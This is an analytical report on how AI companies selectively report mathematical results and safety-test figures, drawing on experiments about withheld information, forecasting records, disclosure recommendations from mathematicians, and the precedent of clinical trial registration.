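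It is unclear whether the models were tested under equal conditions. OpenAI states on the page that scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how long the model reasons. Under Epoch AI's published procedure, a model has a million tokens and must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. Forlini writes that companies usually take rivals' scores from published leaderboards, but the FrontierMath row has no footnote giving the source of the Anthropic figures.

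Reporting only the highest score can make a large difference on such a short test. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of the 41 problems and the effort setting makes no difference. If the company runs it once at each of five settings and reports the highest score, that score will average about 87%. An equally able rival run only once would appear, on average, about seven points behind.

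The software used with a model can affect its score even more. The ARC Prize Foundation confirmed that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, with a powerful set of tools. With the benchmark's standard tools it scored 63%, still well ahead of any other public model. OpenAI put the 99.9% score in the opening paragraph of its announcement.

### Missing denominators in safety claims

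Readers learn little from a percentage if they don't know how many trials it summarises. In an appendix to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) looked for this number in safety claims, such as statements that a model had failed at a dangerous task. The audit covers eight developers, with at most one claim from each, and documents from January 2025 to August 2026.

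Three of the claims included the number of attempts or challenges. OpenAI's o3-mini failed all ten attempts at one task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four reverse-engineering challenges, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of 13 hacking challenges. The claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft did not include a total. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% rate of harmful answers about self-harm, which could mean none in 20, none in 20,000, or a small percentage rounded down. For Mistral, Singh found no suitable document among 50 news posts.

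Even a stated count may be weak evidence. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Anthropic's "none of four" is stronger evidence than four failed attempts would be, because the model had 30 tries at each challenge.

Singh cautions that four out of eight isn't an estimate of how often companies leave out denominators, because the audit used the earliest suitable document from each developer. A company that omitted the denominator from the selected claim may have given it elsewhere. The three counts also can't be compared directly, since OpenAI's refers to attempts and the other two to tasks.

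Companies have an incentive to show that their models can solve mathematics problems but can't do the dangerous tasks in safety tests. More tries make a success more likely, so counting a problem as solved after one success in 30 tries favours the company in mathematics but makes a safety test stricter.

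## Surveys and experiments: how selective reporting affects what people believe

Nobody appears to have directly measured how selective reporting affects what people believe about AI mathematics. A direct study would ask readers how often they think a model succeeds and compare their answers with its true success rate. Economists have run similar tests in laboratory games, where people see only some of the evidence about made-up facts. People have also made forecasts and public statements about AI mathematics on known dates, and these can now be compared with what happened.

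### How people interpret silence

According to the theory of unravelling, an audience should treat silence as bad news, so a company gains nothing by hiding a poor result. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which a sender knows a fact and chooses whether to reveal it, and a receiver then acts on what the sender has revealed. Senders disclosed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough when senders kept quiet.

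An invented example shows how this mistake gives senders a reason to stay silent. Suppose the sender knows a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and earns more when the receiver guesses higher. If senders hide only the 1s and 2s, the hidden numbers average 1.5. A receiver who guesses 2.2 when the sender says nothing is guessing too high, so a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent than by revealing it. If receivers guessed 1.5 instead, that sender would reveal the 2.

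Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act, and these predictions were closely related to how much the senders withheld. This suggests that senders hid bad facts because they correctly expected it to work.

Receivers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback. People who read about AI proofs rarely get such feedback, because companies seldom publish their failed attempts later.

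### People who average what they can see

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied people who know they are receiving only part of the data. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for accurately estimating the average of the six.

1. The participant saw one of the six numbers.
2. The participant guessed whether the average was above or below 100.
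3. The computer showed more of the numbers. After a guess of "above", it showed every remaining number above 100, and added lower ones only if there were fewer than three to show. After a guess of "below", it did the reverse.
4. The participant estimated the average.

Participants knew these rules and had to answer questions about them correctly before they could start.

Suppose a participant sees 130, guesses "above" and is then shown 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130, but each of the two missing numbers must be 50, 70 or 90, because the computer would otherwise have shown it. The missing numbers should therefore average 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six is (130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110.

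A control group received the same information, but where the first group had a missing number, the control group saw that number's expected value, 70 or 130. The two groups' estimates differed greatly, and the first group's leaned in the direction of the first number.

Individual answers were noisy, but Enke could identify the method many participants used. Of these participants, 87% either allowed for the missing numbers exactly or ignored them completely.

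People might ignore missing numbers because the correction is too hard or because they never think of it. To find out which, Enke made the task more complicated without making the correction any harder. In both versions, a participant who had guessed "above" could be sure any missing number was 70. In the simple version every high number was 130, while in the complex version the high numbers ranged from 104 to 150. People ignored the missing numbers much more in the complex version, although they spent longer on it. In another test, an on-screen reminder of the numbers participants couldn't see cut the neglect by about half. Both results suggest that many people don't think of the missing numbers.

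*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where people learned from other players' outcomes. The bias was worse when the other players were more sophisticated, probably because skilled investors turn down bad projects, so the outcomes others see come from unusually good ones. Similarly, a company that is good at choosing problems its model can solve will produce a more impressive list of results, and a careless reader will attribute the list entirely to the model's ability.

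### How far the games resemble news about mathematics

Enke designed the game with news in mind. Newspapers report terror attacks and surprising research findings, but rarely report that nothing happened. The computer in the game chose what to show based on each participant's first guess, whereas an AI company chooses based on how well its model did. In both cases, people have to work out what they haven't been shown.

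Missing information is easier to account for in the games than in the news, because Enke's participants knew how many numbers there were and how the computer decided which to hide. Someone who reads that a model has solved ten open problems usually doesn't know how many it tried. If people often forget about gaps the experimenter has explained, they will probably do no better with gaps nobody has mentioned. Mathematical news is also complicated, and readers trying to understand what a sofic group is may have little attention left for failures that weren't reported.

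Unlike the participants, newspaper readers can hear from rivals and commentators about what a company has omitted. For example, when Willison asked how many other problems OpenAI had spent money on without success, he gave his readers much the same reminder that Enke put on the screen.

Participants in the games also have to estimate an average, which is closer to judging a model's success rate than to judging whether it can prove a particular theorem.

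Readers can also be too sceptical. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI was holding many unpublished proofs, so a reader who took its silence about a problem as a sign of failure would often have been wrong. Always assuming the worst would work well in Jin and colleagues' game, by contrast, because senders there hid bad news.

### "Found solutions": the claim of October 2025

The best-documented overestimate of AI's mathematical ability began with a literature search. One evening in October 2025, Sawhney was browsing Bloom's website and noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to be still open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Sellke, who had recently gone to work for OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

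Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote in an X post quoted by Sherwood News that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more, all of them open for decades. "Previously unsolved" was wrong, and it led readers to think that the model had worked out the solutions itself, although "found" could also mean that it had looked them up. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. The Decoder notes that one of them, Bubeck, used the phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had actually contributed.

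Bloom replied that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found papers that he didn't know about. Hassabis called the affair embarrassing. By early on Monday 20 October, when Fortune published Nusca's (2025) account, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, Weil had deleted the post and OpenAI staff who had spread it had apologised.

OpenAI's staff had real successes to report but made them sound like a more impressive kind of success, which is a different fault from hiding failures. It is still a useful example of what people assume when information is missing. The post didn't explain how the model had obtained the solutions, and journalists at both The Decoder and Sherwood News thought it sounded as if GPT-5 had solved the problems itself.

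It is unclear how many people believed the claim, or for how long. Fortune, Sherwood News and The Decoder all reported it together with the correction, so their readers were unlikely to be misled. Anyone who saw the post on X but missed Bloom's reply may still believe it.

The episode also affected how the press received a later, true claim. When OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, one news outlet added "for real this time" to its headline. The article, *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026), retold the story of Weil's post before explaining the new result. OpenAI had published supporting remarks by outside mathematicians, including Bloom, alongside its announcement. Without these remarks, readers who had learned from October to distrust such announcements would have had good reason to dismiss this one.

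Within a few months, the original claim was also out of date as a guide to AI's limits. By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved. Most of this work was still literature search, but Scientific American reported at least two cases in which a model had produced an original proof with little human input.

### Forecasts that were too low

The same article said that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture three months later, and the Navier–Stokes result followed in September.

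Some mathematicians the magazine interviewed thought people were overestimating AI, and others thought people were underestimating it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that "certain corners of the Internet" had vastly overhyped every result. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that mathematicians who had used only earlier models didn't yet fully appreciate how useful the new ones were. They could both be right, because people can exaggerate each announcement and still fail to foresee how quickly the models will improve. Two mathematicians who had worked closely with the models were already changing jobs. Sawhney took leave from Columbia University to join OpenAI, and Carlo Pagano started a joint position at Google DeepMind.

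*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, before any of this happened, 277 of them answered questions that included the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. According to the panel's own report (LEAP, 2025), they were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The median expert put the chance at 60% by 2040. Bazir gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20%.

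OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year after the experts had answered. If the experts had spread their 20% evenly over the years to 2030, they would have given a proof in the first year only a 4 or 5% chance. One such event could be bad luck for the forecasters, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about ten weeks later. An expert who gave even one such success a 20% chance by 2030 would hardly have expected two by the end of 2026.

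Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, had mixed results:

- In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 forecasters gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025. No solution came, so they were right to be sceptical over that short period.
- In isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance in about November 2025. They thought a human solution more likely, but they took the possibility of an AI one seriously.
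- In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the median date was December 2035. This forecast came from only 17 people, and the question also required a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it can't fairly count as ten years wrong.

Hidden results can explain little of the experts' error. OpenAI began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes on 28 August 2026, almost a year after the panel answered, so nobody could have told the experts what it could do. They misjudged how fast models would improve. Unpublished results from 2025 might have helped them judge the pace, but it is impossible to say how much without seeing those results.

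### Why the October 2026 release surprised mathematicians

Two days after OpenAI published its 372 result families, the blog Proofs and Prompts began posting short signed reactions from mathematicians. The collection, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), relied on volunteers, so it can't show how common each reaction was, but several contributors described what they had expected. Tim Santens had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu opened the section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems in the field. Wu had expected this day to come, "but maybe something like one year later".

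OpenAI published the results 39 days after it began training the model, so its silence about them can account for only a few weeks of that year. If it had posted each proof as soon as the model produced it, Wu would have had the same shock in September.

OpenAI had also given some warning in September, when it posted a notice that mentioned more than 100 solved problems but didn't name them. Reece (2026), a blogger, was more interested in the notice as public relations. After quoting the sentence about the 100 problems, Reece remarked that OpenAI had probably realised it had rushed out the Navier–Stokes result, and that the post "sounds like a good reset".

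The pace also surprised the mathematicians at OpenAI, who presumably saw the results long before outsiders did. If even they didn't expect such fast progress, the speed itself probably caused most of the surprise.

The lack of public access to the model may have mattered more than the delay in publishing its results. Wu had tried many times to use ChatGPT on one of the solved problems, whether Thompson's group F has a property called amenability. OpenAI's internal model proved that it doesn't. "I guess I didn't have the newest model or enough tokens", Wu wrote. Those failed attempts were good evidence about the public model but weak evidence about the internal one. Many mathematicians probably judge AI the same way, by trying whatever model they can use on a problem they know well.

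In August, OpenAI could have given mathematicians a baseline for judging the next model by publishing every problem that Astra had tried, with the outcomes. Mathematicians knew only about ten successes and had heard a rumour of 500 attempts.

Some of the surprise was about the mathematics rather than AI. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a question he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, about whether a quantum computer with the right classical look-up table could carry out any operation efficiently. OpenAI's model proved that it could. Most experts had expected the opposite, so the result would have surprised them even if a person had proved it. Another of the results is that access to random numbers doesn't let a computer with very little memory solve any more problems. Nobody seriously doubted this, so the only news was the proof.

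The order of the results was unexpected too. Leech and colleagues quote Calegari as saying "no one ever imagined" that the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would be proved without the full Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians who thought AI was far from proving the full hypothesis therefore had no reason to expect a proof of the weaker one either.

### The public and working mathematicians

Most of the public hears only about the greatest successes. Judging by Enke's experiment, many people probably overestimate how often models succeed, but no survey seems to have asked them about this. LEAP's survey included 1,022 members of the public, but a person's forecast about a Millennium Prize Problem doesn't show how many of 100 ordinary research problems they think a model would solve.

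Mathematicians can judge how hard a solved problem was, which protects them from some exaggeration, but they can also be too dismissive. Wu noticed that some people were still claiming the problems solved in their own fields weren't very important.

Bad writing can also make a result look worse than it is, and lead experts who judge by the writing alone to underestimate the model that produced it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the proof of one of his favourite problems. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, making similar complaints about the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked towards for many years. She found the paper impossible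 to read without help from AI, although it came with a formal proof in Lean.

Melissa Lee also asked a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, and its answer described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". Readers who use a public model to check a stronger internal model's proofs may therefore reject correct ones.

Even when a company publishes its number of attempts, people who want the figure may not see it. Henry Wilton complained on Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI hadn't shared how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. OpenAI hadn't explained the selection, but it had published a total of about 4,000 attempts, from which anyone could work out an overall failure rate. Wilton may have wanted a separate rate for each field, or he may not have seen the total.

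These beliefs can affect who becomes a mathematician. Henry Bradford worried on the same blog that bright young people might no longer have enough incentive to spend years learning the subject. Students may give up on mathematics too readily if they overestimate how often AI succeeds, or spend years on a problem that a model is about to solve if they underestimate it.

### Investors and governments

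Investors care more about what an AI company can sell than about whether its model has proved a famous theorem, so they need to know how often the public model succeeds and at what cost. Announcements of successes tend to leave this out. Barron and colleagues' experiment suggests that people who invest on the basis of others' visible successes will be too optimistic. But large investors can ask a company for private figures, which the participants in the experiment couldn't do.

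Melissa Lee suggests that results in research-level mathematics may make people more willing to believe that OpenAI is close to artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost all intellectual tasks. She thinks this could help the company before its planned stock market launch, when it reportedly hopes to be valued at up to $1.4 trillion. But nobody has shown that the mathematical results changed what investors would pay.

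For governments, underestimating AI is usually the more dangerous mistake. An official who wants to know whether AI could break a widely used code needs to know what the strongest model can do, even if a company hasn't released it. How often that model fails matters much less, because one success could be enough. The best models can do at least what published results show, and possibly more. Expert forecasts might help officials estimate how much more, but LEAP's panel, where more than a third of respondents worked at policy think tanks, gave too low a probability for the Millennium Prize Problems.

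Officials who relied on published tests would have had outdated information almost immediately. Epoch AI released its test of hard Erdős problems on 1 September 2026. OpenAI says it set a newer model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems that same day, and it had the Navier–Stokes proof four days later.

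## Proposed reporting rules, and how far companies follow them

Between June and October 2026, groups of mathematicians published four documents about how people and companies should present AI results. In the most detailed one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) asks companies to say how many problems their models failed to solve.

### From the Leiden Declaration to an advisory group

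The first document was the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which 16 researchers wrote in the months after a conference at Leiden University. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It asks mathematicians to add a "tool and computational resource disclosure" section to their papers, and people who work with AI companies to meet the same standards. It objects to companies announcing results "on market timelines" in press releases and blog posts, often without a research paper. But the disclosure section describes the attempt that worked, and the declaration doesn't ask for the number of attempts that failed.

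On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medal winners published an open letter. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, explained that the signatories discussed it for only a week because they thought the matter urgent. According to Yicai's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), the letter objects that AI companies use open problems to benchmark their models, whereas mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding. It also blames hasty announcements for serious attribution and plagiarism problems. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agreed with much of this but thought mathematicians had neglected understanding too, and pointed out that the signatories had also been hasty.

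OpenAI responded to the letter by approaching some mathematicians about an external board, which led to AGMAI. AGMAI lists its nine members as François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Hairer signed the letter, while Gowers wrote a blog post explaining why he hadn't. Srivastava had already helped test AI models as an organiser of First Proof.

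Wood said the group would advise any AI company that needed it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). The group can't make companies follow its advice. Hairer expected that companies might ignore the advice or use it for publicity, but thought that mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain afterwards. Jerome Buzzi, replying to Hairer's post, doubted that a lack of advice was the problem, since the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards.

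### What the group asks for

The group published its recommendations on 29 September, eight days after OpenAI announced that the group existed. It had asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* states that "a clear plurality" supported the recommendations, meaning they had more support than any alternative but not necessarily a majority. People chose whether to reply, so the survey can't show what mathematicians in general think.

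The recommendations begin by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. For companies that do so anyway, the group distinguishes two cases. If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as mathematicians normally do. If nobody understands it yet, the company should meet five technical demands:

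1. Search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found them independently. Have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.
2. Deposit the results promptly in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with a permanent identifier for each paper and a record of later changes. Don't use the results to market the model.
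3. For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The group also encourages companies to publish the model's original output.
4. Formalise the proofs as far as possible, and say clearly which parts remain unformalised.
5. Explain how AI came to be used on each problem. When releasing many results at once, also explain how the company chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" the models tried and failed to solve.

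The company should then help pay for the work of understanding the proofs, through existing nonprofit institutions that decide how to spend the money.

The group also wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible. This would make outsiders less likely to underestimate a model.

### Counting failures of comparable difficulty

The fifth demand would do the most to reduce reporting bias. A company would have to report its success rate on comparable problems, so it could not hide a poor record on famous conjectures behind a good record on easy ones. It would also have to explain how it chose the problems, which readers need to know before applying the success rate to any others.

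But somebody has to decide which failures are comparable. Suppose a company announces solutions to ten famous problems. If it counts 40 failures as comparable, its success rate is 20%, and if it counts 190, the rate is 5%. A company could decide in good faith that its failures were on harder problems and leave them out, unless outside mathematicians had sorted the problems beforehand.

The demand also has three gaps. A company that releases one famous proof at a time must explain how it came to use AI on that problem, but it doesn't have to count failures, which is required only when it releases many results together. If the company solves a problem but withholds the solution, the problem may appear in neither the list of results nor the count of failures. And none of the technical demands apply when somebody fully understands the proof, even though understanding one proof doesn't show how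 many other problems the model failed to solve.

### OpenAI's October release against the list

OpenAI published its 372 result families a week after the recommendations came out, and said it had drawn on the recommendations when deciding how to release the results.

| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said that it was important to continue | Not met |
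| Find and cite related work | Published the manuscripts and promised better citations in future | Partly met |
| Write proofs in the usual style | Published manuscripts that some experts found unreadable, and promised improvements in future | Partly met |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while looking for a community-hosted alternative | Not met |
| Record later changes | Kept a public history | Met |
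| Name the model | Called it an "internal frontier model" and identified it as the one that solved Navier–Stokes | Partly met |
| Give the prompts for each result | Gave them for ten | Partly met |
| Summarise the reasoning for each result | Did so for ten | Partly met |
| Give the time and cost of each result | Gave an average amount of computing | Partly met |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Formalised 300 top-line results and promised more | Partly met |
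| Explain how it chose the problems | Gave no explanation | Not met |
| Count the failures on comparable problems | Gave a total of about 4,000 attempted problems, without sorting them by difficulty | Partly met |
| Pay for human understanding through independent institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, without saying who would choose them | Partly met |

"Partly met" covers a wide range of compliance. OpenAI formalised a large share of its main results but gave prompts for fewer than 3% of the result families.

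The public history was useful almost immediately. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) used it to report that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn papers and a construction that the other two depended on. Without that history, readers returning to the repository might not have known why the three papers were gone.

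A week was too short to rewrite 722 manuscripts or find every earlier idea they used, so OpenAI understandably didn't fully meet the first demand. It had much less excuse for not explaining how it chose the problems. Someone at the company compiled the list, and describing how in a page would have taken far less work than formalising even one difficult proof.

Nobody outside the company can say whether it meant the release as marketing. Its post mentioned that it was working to release the model that produced the results, but that would also have helped readers who wanted to use the model.

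OpenAI changed its approach again on 26 October, when it announced three more results. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organised groups to understand the proofs and advised on how to release them. This was closer to the group's principle that mathematicians, rather than AI companies, should direct the work of understanding. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". Experimental scientists would include unsuccessful runs in their raw data, and by that standard the data from the earlier October release should also include the roughly 3,600 problems that didn't lead to a published result.

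### Why OpenAI continued to test internal models

OpenAI says it wants to give scientists its best models, and that testing them on mathematics and other sciences before release helps it develop such tools faster. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused the company of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" because it had ignored the advisory group's main request. The association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

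OpenAI has a good reason for testing, since a developer needs to know what a model can do before selling it. Astra's 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier suggests that questions with known answers can no longer distinguish the best models well. A company could use unpublished questions that mathematicians have already solved, as First Proof did, but experts have to write new ones for each test, while open problems are plentiful.

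However, the need to test does not explain why a company would keep the outcomes private. OpenAI could evaluate a model on open problems and publish every outcome afterwards. If it stopped testing, mathematicians would have less reason to fear that a company will suddenly solve the problem they are working on, but governments and the public would know less about the strongest models. The group's request therefore makes more sense as a way to protect mathematicians than to improve estimates of AI ability.

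### Anthropic and Google

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have responded publicly to the recommendations. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to the Fields medallists' letter, but in his own name. He argued in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that a whole community may need to interpret an AI's proof, as sometimes happens with human ones. His argument about who needs to understand a proof doesn't bear on whether the company should report failures.

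Google DeepMind had met much of the fifth demand before it was written. Its papers on Erdős problems reported how many problems the team had tried and how it had selected them.

Anthropic's record is harder to judge. A commenter on *A Modest Proposal*, signing as AMM, complained that Alpöge had published no prompts or records for several results he obtained with Claude, including the Jacobian counterexample. AMM believed that people had asked Alpöge for them. The complaint is anonymous, but it shows that the argument over disclosure isn't only about OpenAI.

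### What the Harvard summit recommended

The October summit at Harvard treated disclosure mainly as a matter of credit. Harvard CMSA suggests that large teams could list each person's role, such as investigation, validation or writing, as is done in laboratory science. For an AI project, such a list could show who chose the problem, who guided the model and who selected among its answers. The report also recommends repositories for AI-generated results, and says that authors remain responsible for their claims even when these have been checked formally or by AI.

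None of its ten top recommendations is to report the number of failed attempts. It does say departments should value "meaningful partial progress", including when AI-generated work overlaps with it, which would give people more reason to publish attempts that fell short. This would change incentives for academics, but university departments don't decide promotions at AI companies.

### Objections to reporting failures

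In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit argues that anyone who uses AI agents to prove a theorem should explain in detail how they did it, as experimental scientists describe their apparatus. A commenter called Andrew objected that a computer-checked proof is already "more reproducible than most math research". He is right about the theorem, but companies also present their proofs as evidence of what their models can do, and Lean can't check that. Woit replied that he wanted mathematicians to understand the new tools well enough to decide how to deal with them, and wasn't asking for reproducibility.

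Michael Bussmann asked on the same page why we should demand more of a language model than of a person. People would accept a complete proof from a human author without requiring an explanation of where the idea came from. Human mathematicians also don't report most of their failures.

This is a reasonable argument against demanding a story about how the model had its idea. It is weaker against requiring a list of attempts, because a person has time for only a limited number of serious ones. Readers can be sure that a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture didn't work hard on 4,000 others that year, but they can't be sure of this with a model. A company can also sell access to the model, so the model's failures matter to customers, while a professor's usually don't. And the company's computers can record each attempt automatically, whereas a mathematician would have to remember to write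 it down.

A company might have better grounds for keeping complete logs secret. Competitors could learn from the logs how it divides work among agents, which prompts succeed and how much computing it can afford. They could also use a list of attempted problems to choose unsolved ones to try next. But readers can work out a success rate without the logs if they have the list of problems, the conditions and the outcomes. OpenAI has already published a total of attempts, so it evidently doesn't regard every such number as a trade secret.

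A company that wants to keep its list of problems private while the model works can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short string calculated from the file. Changing the file would change the string. If the company adds random text to the file before calculating the string, outsiders can't discover the list by guessing its contents. When the company later publishes the list and the random text, anyone can recalculate the string and confirm that nobody has added or removed a problem.

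The fingerprint alone wouldn't stop a company from preparing 20 lists and revealing only the one on which its model did best. To prevent this, the company would have to number its lists and promise to reveal them all by a stated date. Even then, it could test the model on unlisted problems. An outside auditor could look for such tests by comparing the reported attempts with the computing the company had used, without publishing the confidential records.

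Others object that mathematicians already have too much to read. AHM called the release of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power", and Scientific American reported that journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could check. An expert who spent a week on each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 15 working years to read them all.

A list of failures would give readers very little extra work. It could be a spreadsheet with one row per problem, which they could sort by field or difficulty without opening the failed proofs. The main conflict is between careful presentation and speed. A company that releases its proofs slowly gives mathematicians time to understand each one, but leaves others working on problems that its model has already solved. It could avoid some of this duplicated work by publishing the complete list of outcomes first and the polished papers later,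 although people would then have to wait to check the claimed successes.

One commenter on Woit's post, signing as S, thought the discussion was futile because mathematicians have no leverage over AI companies. S argued that even if every academic stopped using the companies' products, the effect on revenue would be modest. Medicine is a useful comparison because rules there had little effect until somebody could enforce them.

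### What trial registration changed in medicine

Registration is meant to stop clinical researchers from publishing only the trials that went well. Before enrolling patients, researchers enter the trial in a public database and state what they will measure. If they never publish the results, outsiders can at least see that the trial existed.

The US government opened such a database, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Many trials went unregistered until 2004, when the editors of leading medical journals announced they would soon refuse to publish trials that hadn't been registered in advance. Between May and October 2005, as the new rule took effect, the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

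Registration may also have changed what researchers reported. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to name that measure in advance, only two (8%) did. Registration made it much harder to choose the main measure after seeing a trial's results, but it probably wasn't the only cause of the drop. Ordinary treatment had also improved, which left less room for a new drug to help.

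Some researchers got round the rules by registering trials late or changing what they reported. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading journals with the plans made in advance. Only nine had reported their outcomes correctly. The others had left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. Many researchers also missed legal deadlines for reporting results. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre found that 41% of 4,209 trials had posted their results on time and 64% had posted them at all. The US government could have issued fines for missed deadlines but had not done so.

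Registering mathematical attempts would be easier than registering clinical trials, because a company can add a problem to a list in seconds, but it would be much harder to enforce. A clinical trial is difficult to run in secret because it involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients. An AI company can run a model on 1,000 problems overnight and register only the ones it solves. Journals also have less power over AI companies, which can publish a proof on their own websites and check it in Lean.

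It is most reliable for outsiders to choose the problems and run the model, as in the tests by Epoch AI and First Proof. When a company runs its own attempts, buyers and governments probably have more influence than journals, and could refuse to consider a claim about a model's mathematical ability unless it came with a full report. Auditors would still have to compare the report with the original plan, since that is how Goldacre and colleagues found most of the discrepancies in medicine.

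### A template for a complete report

A complete report could fit on two pages. In this invented example, a company tests an unreleased model on 200 open problems.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attempted set | 200 problems. Outside mathematicians chose them and sorted them into 150 specialist problems and 50 famous ones. The company published a fingerprint of the list on 1 March, before the first run, and the list itself on 1 June. |
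| Model | Version 4.1, an internal model. The company didn't change it during the test. |
| Tries | Three per problem, or 600 in total |
| Budget | At most $300 and 24 hours per try. The company spent $141,000 altogether. |
| Tools | Lean, a computer algebra system and a fixed library of papers, without internet access |
| Human guidance | One standard prompt, which the company published. Nobody gave hints or chose which tries to count. |
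| Checking | Lean checked the proofs, and outside mathematicians checked that the formal statements matched the problems. |

The report would then give the outcome for every problem, with a summary for each level of difficulty.

| Outcome | Specialist problems | Famous problems |
|---|---|---|
| New solution in all three tries | 6 | 0 |
| New solution in two tries | 4 | 0 |
| New solution in one try | 8 | 1 |
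| Correct, but already in the literature | 3 | 0 |
| Nobody has finished checking | 9 | 2 |
| No solution | 120 | 47 |
| Total | 150 | 50 |

The model found new solutions to 18 of the 150 specialist problems, or 12%. If all the unchecked answers are correct and new, the total rises to 27, or 18%. For the famous problems, the range is 2% to 6%. Each new solution has cost about $7,400 so far, including the cost of failed attempts.

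Readers can also estimate how often the model would succeed with only one try. On the specialist problems, it found a confirmed new solution in 34 of 450 tries (6 × 3 + 4 × 2 + 8), or about 8%. On the famous ones, it did so once in 150 tries.

The company could still put the famous proof in its headline. If it then spent more money on the 47 famous problems the model had failed to solve, it would list those attempts separately, with their own budget and outcomes, and leave the original figures unchanged.
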